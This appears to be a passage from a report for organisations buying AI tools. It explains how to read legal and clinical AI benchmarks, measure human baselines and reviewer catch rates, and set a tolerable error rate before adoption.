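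The accuracy score here is the share of available points a product earned, not the share of its answers that were right. Markers gave each answer up to three points, with two for an answer that reached the right conclusion but contained minor errors or omissions, and none for a wrong or missing answer. A product would score 80% if four-fifths of its answers were perfect and the rest were wrong, or if two-fifths were perfect and the rest had minor flaws. Most firms would much prefer the second product because none of its answers were wrong.

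This matters when comparing the products with lawyers, who had a lower average score but fewer zeros. The lawyers tended to write short answers and lose points for omissions. On whether the Federal Trade Commission can regulate nonprofit organisations, they scored 18% and the AI products 80% to 100%, mainly because the lawyers did not explain the exceptions. On a question about a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker" in California, the lawyers scored 100% and the AI products between 3% and 80%. The lawyers recognised that the question was about securities, while some of the products thought it was about real estate. A partner can ask a colleague to expand an incomplete answer, but confident advice about the wrong area of law is harder to correct.

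The report also states that the AI products beat the lawyers by an average of 31 points on 150 questions, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points where they did better. Averaged over the whole test, those margins would put the AI products about 21 points ahead, but their overall lead was between five and nine points. Vals AI may have calculated the margins from the best AI answer to each question. A firm that used only one of the products would not always get the best answer, so the overall scores are safer to use.

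Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that the lawyers had no strong incentive to keep researching and no supervising partner to send weak answers back. The 69% score is therefore a useful baseline for one firm's lawyers working alone on somebody else's questions, but a weaker guide to the reviewed work that a client receives.

### Fifty-state surveys

Lawyers who advise employers or insurers across the United States often need to compare state laws on a single point. The Department of Labor publishes tables of such comparisons for unemployment insurance, and its attorneys spend more than six months on each edition. Researchers turned these tables into a benchmark called LaborBench, with questions such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while they start a business.

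*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) used 1,647 of its yes-or-no questions to test the survey features of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI, along with STARA, a research system built at Stanford. Westlaw AI answered 58% correctly, Lexis+ AI 64% and STARA 83%. Westlaw AI answered yes far too often, so it found 91% of the provisions that existed (recall), but only half of its yes answers were right (precision). Lexis+ AI was right in 69% of its yes answers but found only 29% of the provisions. A lawyer could correct Westlaw AI's list by checking each entry and deleting the wrong ones, which is tedious, but correcting Lexis+ AI's list would mean searching the statutes of every state it had left out.

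The tools were not tested under equal conditions. Westlaw's survey tool accepts only 300 characters, so the researchers had to cut most of the context from their questions, whereas Lexis+ AI accepts 5,000. STARA had search filters tailored to the topics and took most of an hour to produce a survey, which the commercial tools advertise doing "in minutes". Some of the researchers had also helped build STARA. Their involvement is a reason for caution about the size of its lead, but less so about the commercial tools' low scores, because the Department of Labor supplied the reference answers.

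A buyer may also see STARA's accuracy given as 92%. The researchers reached that figure after rechecking STARA's apparent errors against the statutes and finding that the Department's attorneys had missed many provisions. They did not recheck the commercial tools' errors in the same way, so the fair comparison with Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI uses STARA's original 83%. In a sample of 47 cases where Westlaw AI answered yes and the Department answered no, Westlaw AI was right in five, so a full recheck would probably have raised its score by only a few points.

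### Why the results differ

The benchmarks cover few of the same products. Vals AI tested neither Westlaw nor Lexis+ AI, and the two Stanford teams tested different features of both, at different times. The tasks also differ, since an open question about one state's law needs a handful of good sources, while a survey needs the right provision from each of fifty codes. The Vals report and the survey test overlap only on fifty-state questions, and there their results agree. Vals AI included one such question, and all participants, including the lawyers, struggled with it.

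The marking rules would produce different scores even for identical answers.

| Feature of the answer | Magesh and colleagues | Vals AI | Afane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| One small factual error in a long, otherwise correct answer | Hallucinated | Two of three points for accuracy | No effect if the yes or no is right |
| Right conclusion, but the source does not support it | Hallucinated | Loses points for sources, not accuracy | No effect |
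| Correct, but part of the answer is missing | Accurate | Loses points for accuracy | No effect if the yes or no is right |
| The tool declines to answer | Incomplete | Zero, or a few points for a helpful explanation | Not a category; a state missing from a Lexis+ AI list counts as no |

If each of a tool's answers contained one small error but was otherwise correct, the tool would have a hallucination rate of 100% under the 2024 Stanford rules and an accuracy score of 67% from Vals AI.

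The error rate also depends on the unit counted, as it does for clinical notes. In the test by Das and colleagues, the GPT-5 system hallucinated in 20.1% of its answers but in only 1.5% of its individual claims, with about 18 claims per answer. When the researchers counted only claims that the evidence contradicted, the rate per answer fell to 10.7%.

Even the way a benchmark scores refusals can reverse a finding. Das and colleagues found that questions with a false premise were especially likely to cause hallucinations, while in the 2024 Stanford study the tools were most accurate on such questions. The two studies tested different systems, but they also used different scoring rules. The Stanford team gave credit to a tool that declined to answer and explained that it had found no relevant sources, but only on false-premise questions.

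### Who took part, and who could withdraw

Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and vLex are absent from the Vals research report. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication. According to LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025), LexisNexis withdrew from every task except research after the first report was written. Vals AI then moved research into a separate study, and the vendors that had signed up for research chose not to be included. Artificial Lawyer writes that at least one major vendor took part and then did not want its results made public.

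A vendor may have good reasons to withdraw. Some vendors complained that three months between test and publication was too long, and Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* predicted the same objection. Large companies also have more to lose from coming second. A buyer should not assume that an absent product did badly, but can ask the vendor whether it took part and, if so, what the product scored.

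The right to withdraw also makes the remaining products look more accurate than they are. Imagine ten products that would each answer 75% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, most would score between about 70% and 80% by chance. If the five with the lowest scores withdrew, the published average would be about 77%, even though each product's long-run accuracy is 75%.

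Buyers may also want to check where the tester's income comes from. Vals AI discloses that at least one participant is a customer. Blind marking makes it hard to favour a customer when scoring answers, but not when choosing tasks, setting weights or deciding what to emphasise. The press can have similar ties. Lerner, who covered the Stanford dispute for Law360, disclosed that LexisNexis owns the publication. The article quotes Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, suggesting that law firms use their purchasing power to make vendors submit to public benchmarks. A firm could begin by asking every vendor on its shortlist to enter the next benchmark and give up the right to withdraw.

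### Questions the model may have seen

The public text used to train a language model may include a published benchmark's questions and answers, a problem researchers call contamination. A model trained on them can score well by reproducing the answers, and its score will then overstate how well it does on a new client's problem.

The tests described here differ in how well they keep vendors from getting the questions or answers in advance. Vals AI showed no vendor its questions beforehand and publishes only some of them. Magesh and colleagues released a random half of their questions and kept the rest for later tests. LaborBench is less protected because the Department of Labor publishes the tables behind the benchmark, although the commercial tools' scores suggest that the tables helped them little.

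Keeping test questions secret is fully effective only the first time they are used. Testing a hosted product means sending it the questions, which the vendor can then store and use to fix the particular failures. A higher score on the same questions the next year might reflect a better product or just those fixes. The best protection is to use questions written after the model's training ended, for instance about a judgment from last month. A buyer can also reword some published questions, changing the names and the jurisdiction, and check whether the tool still answers them correctly.

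### The model or the product

Many legal benchmarks test language models, not the products that firms buy. LegalBench, a collection of open-source legal reasoning tasks, is the best known. In most of its tasks, the model analyzes a text it is given, such as a contract clause. It does not have to find the relevant law, a step where many errors in legal research begin.

Most of the latest tests are of this kind. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* covers US research questions, but it ranks models and uses another language model to mark the answers. In November 2026, EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* reported a test of 23 models as a first guide for people with civil legal problems. The models were better at explaining the law than at directing people to local services, a task on which they met only 30% to 50% of the criteria. There are exceptions,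 and a forum user posting as Guest pointed to one in *Found a benchmark report on GPT sol, Harvey and Lucio AI*. It is a benchmark from Singapore that includes commercial legal products, though an anonymous post is only a reason to read the benchmark itself.

A model's score is still somewhat useful, because a product is unlikely to do well if its underlying model is bad at reading contracts. But a product can do badly even if the model scores well, because the vendor's search and instructions can also cause errors, and the vendor may use a cheaper model than the one in the table.

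Accuracy can vary even within one product. Afane and colleagues put 24 of their questions to Lexis+ AI in two ways, first as a survey of all states and then for three states at a time. Half the answers changed, and accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. The buyer therefore needs to know which feature the testers used and how they phrased their requests. Vals AI sent each question as a single prompt with no follow-up, which is not how most lawyers work. Tara Waters, a consultant who worked on the Vals AI report, told Artificial Lawyer that the report did not cover research for court filings, where invented citations have caused the most trouble.

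### When a lead is too small to matter

If a tool gets 80% of 200 questions right, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or about 5.5 percentage points, on either side. Its long-run accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5% to 85.5%. Partial credit, as in the Vals report, narrows the interval somewhat, but not enough to distinguish a product at 78% from one at 81%. If each product were tested on a separate sample of 200 questions, the margin of error on that three-point difference would be about eight points.

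A test of this size can still reveal large differences. In the 2024 Stanford study, the 16-point gap between the hallucination rates of Westlaw and Lexis+ AI was about twice its margin of error.

Smaller gaps need a paired analysis, which is possible because both products answered the same questions. The analyst counts only the questions that one product got right and the other got wrong, since the rest don't show which is better. Suppose one product got 162 of 200 right (81%) and the other 156 (78%). If they differed on just six questions and the first product won all six, a result that one-sided would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so the lead is probably real. If they differed on 40 and the first won 23 to 17, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than 40% of the time. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so a buyer who needs to know whether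 the lead is real has to ask for the results question by question.

The gaps between the leading models on LegalBench are too small to help a buyer choose, whether or not they are statistically significant, so a vendor's advertised first place there is of little use. Vals AI's *LegalBench* table of 1 October 2026 lists Claude Fable 5 first with 88.56%, Claude Fable 5.1 second with 88.51% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.30%. The difference between the first two amounts to one answer in 2,000. Grok 4.7 scores lower than Grok 4.5, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, is only two and a half points behind the leader. Models have improved greatly since then, so the leaders most likely already solve nearly every task that separates a good model from a mediocre one. Some of their remaining failures may come from ambiguous questions or mistakes in the reference answers.

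The top scores on Legal Research Bench are further from 100% because a model gets credit for a question only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which has about nine items on average. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 55.77%, and three models tie for second with 55.29%. Those percentages are consistent with a test of 208 questions, in which case the leader passed one more question than each of the other three. A score of 56% can still come from mostly correct answers, since a model that satisfied 94% of the items, with its misses scattered at random, would complete the checklist on about 56% of the questions.

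### Using an old test to plan a new one

Suppose a firm that advises employers in three states is considering Lexis+ AI. The 2024 Stanford rates are too old to use, and the Vals report does not cover the product. The survey test is the closest match, since it covers employment-related law and is fairly recent. The firm would rarely use the fifty-state feature, so the 83% figure for three states at a time is more relevant. But that figure comes from 24 questions, all about exclusions from unemployment insurance, and its confidence interval runs from about 64% to 93%.

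This is too vague to justify a purchase but enough to design a trial. In the survey test, the product's main weakness was failing to find relevant provisions, so the firm should include questions for which its own lawyers already know every relevant statute, and count what the product misses. It should run the questions in the mode its lawyers would use, and ask LexisNexis what has changed since the researchers ran their test. It can use the Stanford definitions to mark the answers, and add a category for omissions, which those definitions don't count as errors.

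## Setting the highest error rate the organisation will accept

Before a firm tests a tool, it needs to set a tolerable error rate, the highest error rate it will accept. Without one, a trial that finds errors in 6% of drafts won't settle whether the tool is good enough, because partners will call 6% low or high depending on whether they want the tool.

A buyer should set the limit before testing begins, just as auditors set a tolerable rate before they draw a sample. People become attached to a tool while they test it, and after three months of work a limit of 5% can start to look arbitrary when the tool scores 6%. Markers who know the tool has narrowly failed may also decide that a few serious errors were minor. Severity is open to a lot of disagreement. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports and intended all of them to be clinically significant, but radiologists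 graded 71% of the hallucinations insignificant. The radiologists may well have been right, but a buyer should settle such disagreements before a purchase depends on them. It should write down the limit with examples of each severity grade, and have someone who gains nothing from the savings sign it.

Each severity grade needs its own limit, because under a single limit a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong dose. Taylor and colleagues had physicians grade errors from 0 to 5 by the harm they could cause if nobody corrected them. Most buyers need only two or three grades. The limits should also differ between tasks. In *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) points out that lawyers can accept more fabricated citations in an exploratory memo than in a filed brief.

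### What an error costs, and who pays

The buyer starts by listing the kinds of error the tool could make, the harm each would do if it went uncorrected, and who would bear that harm. If a bookkeeping tool misses a duplicate invoice, the client goes without the money until someone recovers it. If a legal tool misses a filing deadline, the client may lose the claim, and the firm may face a negligence suit. If an AI scribe omits an allergy, the patient bears nearly all of the harm.

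Time savings look larger when nobody checks for errors. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who each get an AI draft of a one-page brief. One checks the draft against company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it after six minutes. The second analyst saved 28 minutes more, but left two wrong figures for readers to rely on.

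Many organisations can't say how long an average error takes to put right. Lijo suggests calculating the break-even point, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task that reach the user. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an average error takes less than 600 minutes (ten hours) to put right. A manager who can't estimate the average may still be confident that it is more than ten hours.

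The cost of the tool has to include the time people spend reviewing its drafts. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies to patients than writing the replies themselves. In simulations of AI scribes described in *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

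### How often people make the same errors

The next step is to measure the human baseline, the error rate of qualified people doing the same task under stated conditions. In clinical documentation this rate is often high, though managers who have never measured it may assume that it is close to zero. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* (Verma, Bains and colleagues, 2026) summarises several older studies. In one, trainee doctors left 22.9% of the data out of their written notes for ward rounds and 42.4% out of their spoken presentations. In another, teams on intensive care rounds communicated 38.9% of laboratory data inaccurately, mostly by leaving it out. Studies outside intensive care found error rates of 7% to 21% in clinical documentation.

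Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, audited 98 clinician-written notes from two collections that researchers commonly use as reference answers. Every note differed materially from its consultation transcript, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. Language models did the auditing, and no clinician confirmed the results. A good note also leaves some things out on purpose, so these figures are best read as an upper bound.

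A buyer can't compare one of these rates directly with a tool's error rate, because a measured error rate depends heavily on who does the marking. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If a clinic had doctors mark its staff's notes and software mark the tool's, the tool's error rate could look about four times as high as the staff's even if both were equally accurate.

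*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) compared radiologists' original reports with AI-generated ones for the same 600 chest X-ray studies from the Mayo Clinic. Three radiologists assessed both reports for each study without knowing which was which, and graded them as acceptable, in need of a minor correction, or critically wrong. After excluding studies with missing or invalid assessments, the researchers found critical errors in 3.0% of the original reports and 4.6% of the AI reports. The share of acceptable sentences was almost identical, at 97.7% and 97.4%, so a buyer who looked only at that measure would have missed that the AI reports contained critical errors about 50% more often. Half the studies were chosen because the patients had tubes or catheters, so the pooled rates are a poor estimate of error rates in everyday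 work.

A fair comparison between AI and people also requires giving both the same information. NEJM Clinician describes a Veterans Health Administration study in which 11 AI scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of five simulated visits, and six blinded raters scored them. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) reports that the AI notes were consistently lower in quality. The shared recordings make this a fair test of who writes the better note from a recording, but most doctors write from memory between patients, and their ordinary notes may be worse than the ones in the study.

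An organisation can measure its own baseline by taking a random sample of recent work and running the tool on the same items with the same source material. It then removes names and formatting that reveal who or what produced each item, shuffles the two sets together, and gives them to markers who apply one set of definitions. Staff should have done the work under normal time pressure, ideally before they knew anyone would measure it. If a senior colleague usually checks the work, the organisation should measure the error rate after that check, since that is the version clients receive now.

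Comparing the tool and people on the same items matters because some items are hard for everyone. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit that found omissions in six of 50 AI drafts. Six physicians had each written notes by hand for those six cases, and 21 of their 36 notes had the same omission. Counting all six omissions against the tool would have exaggerated how much worse it was than the physicians.

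Published baselines are scarcer in bookkeeping and law. Digits' comparison with outsourced accountants was a vendor's own test. The lawyers' 69% in the Vals report includes partial credit, so it can't be converted into an error rate. A bookkeeping firm can measure its own error rate by having two accountants recategorise a sample of last year's transactions without seeing the original categories, then comparing their answers with the ledger as it stood at month-end, before year-end corrections.

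### How many errors reviewers catch

Vendors and regulators generally assume that a professional will correct the tool's mistakes. Few organisations know their catch rate, which is the share of the tool's errors that reviewers find and correct. *From authoring to editing* notes that studies of AI scribes in use have measured documentation time and workload but not whether clinicians catch the errors. According to Williams, studies in law measure how often particular tools fail but not how severe the failures are or how likely someone is to notice them.

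The available figures are mostly medical and vary widely. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of about 88%. By contrast, in the study of laboratory data cited by Verma and colleagues, the team on the ward round noticed only 7.8% of the errors. Those were human errors in spoken presentations, so the comparison is loose, but the result shows that having several professionals present doesn't guarantee a high catch rate.

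Catch rates are likely to be lower for omissions, because they leave nothing on the page to notice. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians to review AI-written medical summaries with the source documents at hand. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions unaided and 60.3% when software flagged likely ones. The study also reports 79.0% "coverage" with the software, but this seems to include omissions that the software flagged and the clinicians did not identify themselves. The 60.3% is therefore the better figure for a buyer, though it needs caution because the study included only 75 reviews. For legal drafts, Williams argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the research, which removes most of the reason for using the tool.

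Individual reviewers also differ in how many errors they catch. In a study cited by Fox and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the words missing from reports, averaging 61.8%. In the emergency department audit, one draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted the passage, and the least experienced one left it in.

Reviewers also tend to accept what a machine suggests, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced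 ones.

Fluent writing may make this worse, although the review found no study that tested this directly. Good prose is a poor sign of accuracy. AAFP's *AI* describes a blinded comparison of 100 hospital discharge summaries in which the AI versions contained more errors than the physicians' but were rated more concise and coherent. Lijo cites an experiment in which consultants received AI help with a task that looked ordinary but the model handled badly. They worked faster than colleagues without AI but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. They may have trusted the model too much, or seen little reason to check carefully in an experiment.

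The catch rate can also fall because the tool improves. Lijo models a reviewer who keeps checking only while another minute is worth the time. In his example, finding an error takes five minutes on average and an uncorrected error wastes ten hours. The reviewer then lets errors through in about 0.85% of items, whether 10% or 2% of the drafts had errors to begin with. The catch rate is about 92% in the first case and 58% in the second. Real reviewers won't follow the model exactly, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a catch rate measured on a poor tool will hold for a better one.

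A written policy is no substitute for measurement. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, in which a lawyer filed hallucinations even though the law firm's policy required lawyers to verify AI output independently. Counting how many drafts reviewers accept unchanged is not enough either, because a high acceptance rate can mean a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer.

A more direct method is to plant known errors in drafts and count how many the reviewers correct. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers this way by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, so a firm that plants only wrong facts will probably overestimate the share of errors its reviewers catch.

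The organisation should plant errors the tool made during the trial, in roughly the proportions in which they occurred. It should spread them thinly through ordinary work, because reviewers will become unusually vigilant if every second draft contains one. Someone outside the review has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that reviewers miss before the work reaches a client or a patient's record.

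For tools that send only doubtful items to a person, as some bookkeeping products do, the catch rate is the share of errors the software flags multiplied by the share of those flagged errors that the person corrects. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of US food-assistance payments, assumes that software flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors it flags. At those rates, only 64% of detectable errors get fixed. Reviewers who look only at flagged items also never see the kinds of error the software can't detect.

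### Deriving the limit

The buyer can now calculate the residual error rate, the rate of errors left after review:

**Residual error rate = draft error rate × (1 − catch rate)**

In this invented example, human work costs 20 per item and 2% of items contain an error, which costs 500. The full cost of human work is 20 + 0.02 × 500, or 30 per item. The tool costs 8 per item including review, and reviewers catch 60% of its errors. If *q* is the tool's error rate before review, its full cost per item is 8 + *q* × 0.4 × 500, which equals the cost of human work when *q* is 11%.

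| | Residual error rate | Full cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Human work | 2.0% | 30 |
| Tool, 5% draft error rate | 2.0% | 18 |
| Tool, 8% draft error rate | 3.2% | 24 |
| Tool, 11% draft error rate | 4.4% | 30 |

On cost alone, the buyer should accept any draft error rate below 11%. But at 11%, errors would remain in 4.4% of the items that leave the organisation, more than twice the human rate. To hold the residual rate at 2%, the draft error rate must be no more than 5% (2% ÷ 0.4).

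Suppose the organisation handles 10,000 items a year and buys a tool with an 11% draft error rate. The organisation saves 120,000 on the work, and the 240 additional errors cost 120,000. It breaks even only if it pays for those errors itself. If clients or patients bear the cost, the organisation gains 120,000 at their expense.

The cost calculation allows more errors as the buyer's share of the harm shrinks. If the buyer counted only the 100 it would itself pay for each error, the break-even draft error rate would rise to 35%, and 14% of finished items would contain an error. The buyer therefore also needs a separate cap on serious errors that applies however much money the tool saves. The human baseline is a reasonable starting point for that cap, although some organisations will want the tool to do better than their staff.

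Splitting the same example by severity gives the following limits.

| Severity grade | Human error rate, used as the cap | Catch rate | Highest acceptable draft error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1.7% | 62% | 4.5% |
| Serious | 0.3% | 40% | 0.5% |

A tool with errors in 3% of its drafts would meet the overall limit of 5%. But if a third of those errors were serious, 0.6% of finished items would contain a serious error. That is twice the human rate, so the tool should fail.

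These limits depend on the catch rate, which the buyer will know only roughly. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 46%. At that rate, the draft error rate must stay below 3.7% to keep the residual rate within 2%. A cautious buyer will set the limit using the low end of the range, especially for serious errors, which are usually too few for a precise estimate.

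A tool with an error rate above the limit may still be usable with better review. If a second check cost another 4 per item and raised the catch rate to 80%, the buyer could accept a draft error rate of 10%. The full cost would be 22 per item, still well below the 30 for human work. For some errors, requiring a check of every item makes more sense than setting a rate. A law firm can look up every citation in a brief before filing it, and a court is unlikely to excuse invented citations even if they make up only 0.5% of the total.

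## Whether automated work should meet a stricter standard than human work

A buyer that caps a tool's serious errors at the human baseline holds software and staff to the same standard. Many people think software should do better. Some of their reasons support a lower error rate, while others support a different requirement, such as a limit on how errors cluster or a named person responsible for them.

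### What people say they would accept

An AI tool that sorted knee X-rays for osteoarthritis at a Copenhagen hospital misclassified the first patient on its first day of use, and the team became more sceptical than it had expected. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues then polled their radiology department at a morning meeting, as they describe in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (2023). On average, the 44 staff polled would accept mistakes in 11.3% of knee reports by people and 6.8% of those by an AI.

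The poll was informal. Everyone answered the question about people first, secretaries and administrators took part, and the researchers removed one respondent who would have allowed the AI an error rate of 80%. With that person included, the average limits would be about 11.7% for people and 8.4% for the AI. In earlier tests against experts, human readers misjudged 10% to 14% of knees and the tool misjudged 13%, so a limit of 6.8% would have ruled out the tool, and also the human readers if the department had applied it to them.

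A larger Swedish survey found even higher demands. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2025 postal survey of random samples of 500 physicians and 500 other adults, in which 45% of the physicians and 31% of the other adults replied. In one case, a nurse decides which patients with chest pain need an urgent referral and catches 84 of every 100 emergencies. Physicians wanted an AI to catch 95, and the public wanted it to catch all 100. The nurse also makes an urgent referral for 66 of every 100 patients who don't need one, and both groups wanted the AI to cut that to 50. Arvidsson notes in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that a tool can catch every serious illness by declaring everyone sick, so the difficulty is meeting both demands at once.

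The Swedish respondents compared an AI with how the nurse performs now. They might also want nurses to miss fewer than 16 emergencies in 100, so their answers don't prove a double standard. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021) tested for a double standard directly in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*. They randomly assigned a representative sample of 3,086 Germans to judge either algorithms or human experts on tasks such as selecting job applicants, and found no consistent difference in the error rates people would accept. Respondents over 29 allowed the experts one or two more errors per 100, while younger ones were more lenient towards the algorithms. People accepted error rates of only 5% to 7% from algorithms, although they expected rates of 20% to 30%.

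A clinic can use surveys like these to anticipate that patients will complain or that doctors will refuse to use a tool. It can't use them to find which limit would harm the fewest people, because respondents could ask for near-perfection without giving anything up. Preferences look different when people have to make trade-offs. Clinton, Foss and Bloomfield (2026), in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions made by AI*, asked readers of a charity's newsletter to rank combinations of error rate, speed, human or AI reader, and a second check. Among the 181 people who finished, the error rate and the second check each accounted for about a third of the weight in the rankings, and whether a person or an AI read the scan accounted for 11%. The participants were volunteers and about half did not finish, but the rankings are closer to the choice a buyer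 faces than the survey answers are.

### One fault repeated across every client

In an experiment reported in *The AI Double Standard* (2024), participants thought worse of AI systems in general after one behaved badly, but did not think worse of people in general after one person did. Generalising from one AI system is unfair to unrelated products but reasonable for copies of the same product, because they share its faults. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each organisation that adopts it and still do more harm overall than independent, less consistent judgments, because its failures coincide.

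An average error rate hides this difference. Suppose a bookkeeping firm has 100 clients with 1,000 transactions each, and compares two processes that both get 1% of transactions wrong. One makes scattered errors that are as likely to raise a client's profit as to lower it. The other miscodes every foreign-currency payment, always in the direction that raises profit, and makes no other errors. Four importers make all of those payments, 250 each. Each error misstates profit by 100.

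| | Scattered errors | One class always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong transactions | 1,000 of 100,000 | 1,000 of 100,000 |
| Clients affected | Practically all 100 | 4 |
| Errors per affected client | About 10 | 250 |
| Typical net effect on an affected client's profit | About 300 | 25,000 |
| Chance that a pilot with ten random clients finds no errors | Practically zero | 65% |
| Transactions a person must check to correct every error, once the pattern is known | 100,000 | 1,000 |

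The second process is better for 96 clients but disastrous for the other four, and a firm that tried it on ten clients would probably find no errors. The timing of the losses can differ too. A law firm whose staff make scattered mistakes might face one negligence claim a year, while a firm whose tool applies an outdated filing deadline might face none for nine years and ten in the next. Both average one claim a year, but the second firm may not be able to pay ten in a single year.

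People also repeat faults. A partner who misreads a new tax rule can teach the mistake to a whole department, though usually not to every other firm in the country. Once someone has found a repeated fault, it is much easier to correct than scattered errors, as the last row of the table shows. The bookkeeping firm could send every foreign-currency payment to a person and keep the tool for everything else. This argument therefore supports searching for the kinds of work the tool gets wrong, since a lower limit on the average error rate would not have protected the four importers if the pilot had missed them.

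Checking one product with another helps less than a buyer might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on their errors more often, even when different companies had built them. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Neither test involved professional drafts, where there are many more ways to be wrong, so two legal products could share fewer errors.

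Checking an answer with a second product is still better than asking the first one again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer each time they are asked a question, but that these errors frequently differ between models. As models get larger, errors that vary between attempts become much rarer, while consistent errors stay about as common or increase. If the same is true of commercial tools, consistent errors may make up a growing share of a product's remaining errors as its error rate falls.

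### Errors that reviewers do not expect

Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, argue that professions have built their checks around human weaknesses. Hospital staff count instruments after surgery and bookkeepers enter each transaction twice. People tend to go wrong at the edge of what they know or when they are tired, and they often admit that they are unsure. Language models make mistakes on easy and hard subjects alike, and sound as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. A supervisor who knows that a trainee is weak on pensions can read the pensions section twice, but has no similar way to know which sections of an AI draft to reread.

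The same product can make both the errors Schneier and Sanders describe, which do not cluster by topic, and errors that affect a whole class of cases. The model may err unpredictably, while a fault in the vendor's search or data import affects every document of one type. Even when the model always fails on a certain class of cases, the failures may look random to a reviewer, because those cases need not share anything a person would find difficult.

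If AI errors are harder to spot, a catch rate measured on the tool's own errors already reflects this, so lowering the limit again would count the same problem twice. A stricter limit is easier to defend if the buyer has guessed the catch rate or measured it on human errors.

AI errors can also be more harmful than human ones, even when they are no more frequent. Danish researchers adjusted a chest X-ray tool, which was not a language model, until it missed as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports had, 158 each. A radiologist then graded the misses without knowing whether they came from the tool or the reports. HCPLive's *AI Tool Can Rule Out Unremarkable Pathology on Chest X-Ray* gives the rate of critical misses as 2.2% for the AI and 1.1% for the radiologists. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), lead researcher Louis Plesner suggests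 that radiologists, unlike the tool, take the patient's situation into account. He concludes that a tool that reports normal X-rays on its own must be more sensitive than a radiologist.

Plesner asks for fewer misses from the AI so that patients come to no more harm than they do now. This holds the AI to an equal standard for harm, which here requires a stricter one for the number of errors. The tool could meet it at settings that caught at least 98% of abnormal X-rays. It then had fewer critical misses than the radiologists' reports and could still clear between a quarter and a half of the unremarkable X-rays. A buyer who set separate limits for each severity grade would reach the same conclusion without a general rule about AI.

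### Discipline and learning

A firm can retrain, demote or dismiss an employee who makes bad mistakes. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal for governing false statements by AI, gives this as one reason to hold AI and people to different standards. Personal liability discourages employees from lying, and nobody can hold a model to account in the same way. Lenskjold et al. add that people forgive their colleagues' mistakes partly because colleagues learn. But regulators usually approve medical AI in a "locked" form, which gives the same result for the same X-ray on day 100 as on day one.

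Learning changes the comparison. Suppose a new bookkeeper miscodes 3% of transactions in the first year and 1% in each later year, while a tool stays at 2%. The bookkeeper's average is 2% after two years, the same as the tool's, and 1.4% after five. But if bookkeepers leave every two years, their average stays at 2%. The buyer should compare the tool with the staff it would have over the life of the contract. Many commercial language tools can change after purchase, so the tool's error rate may change over that time too.

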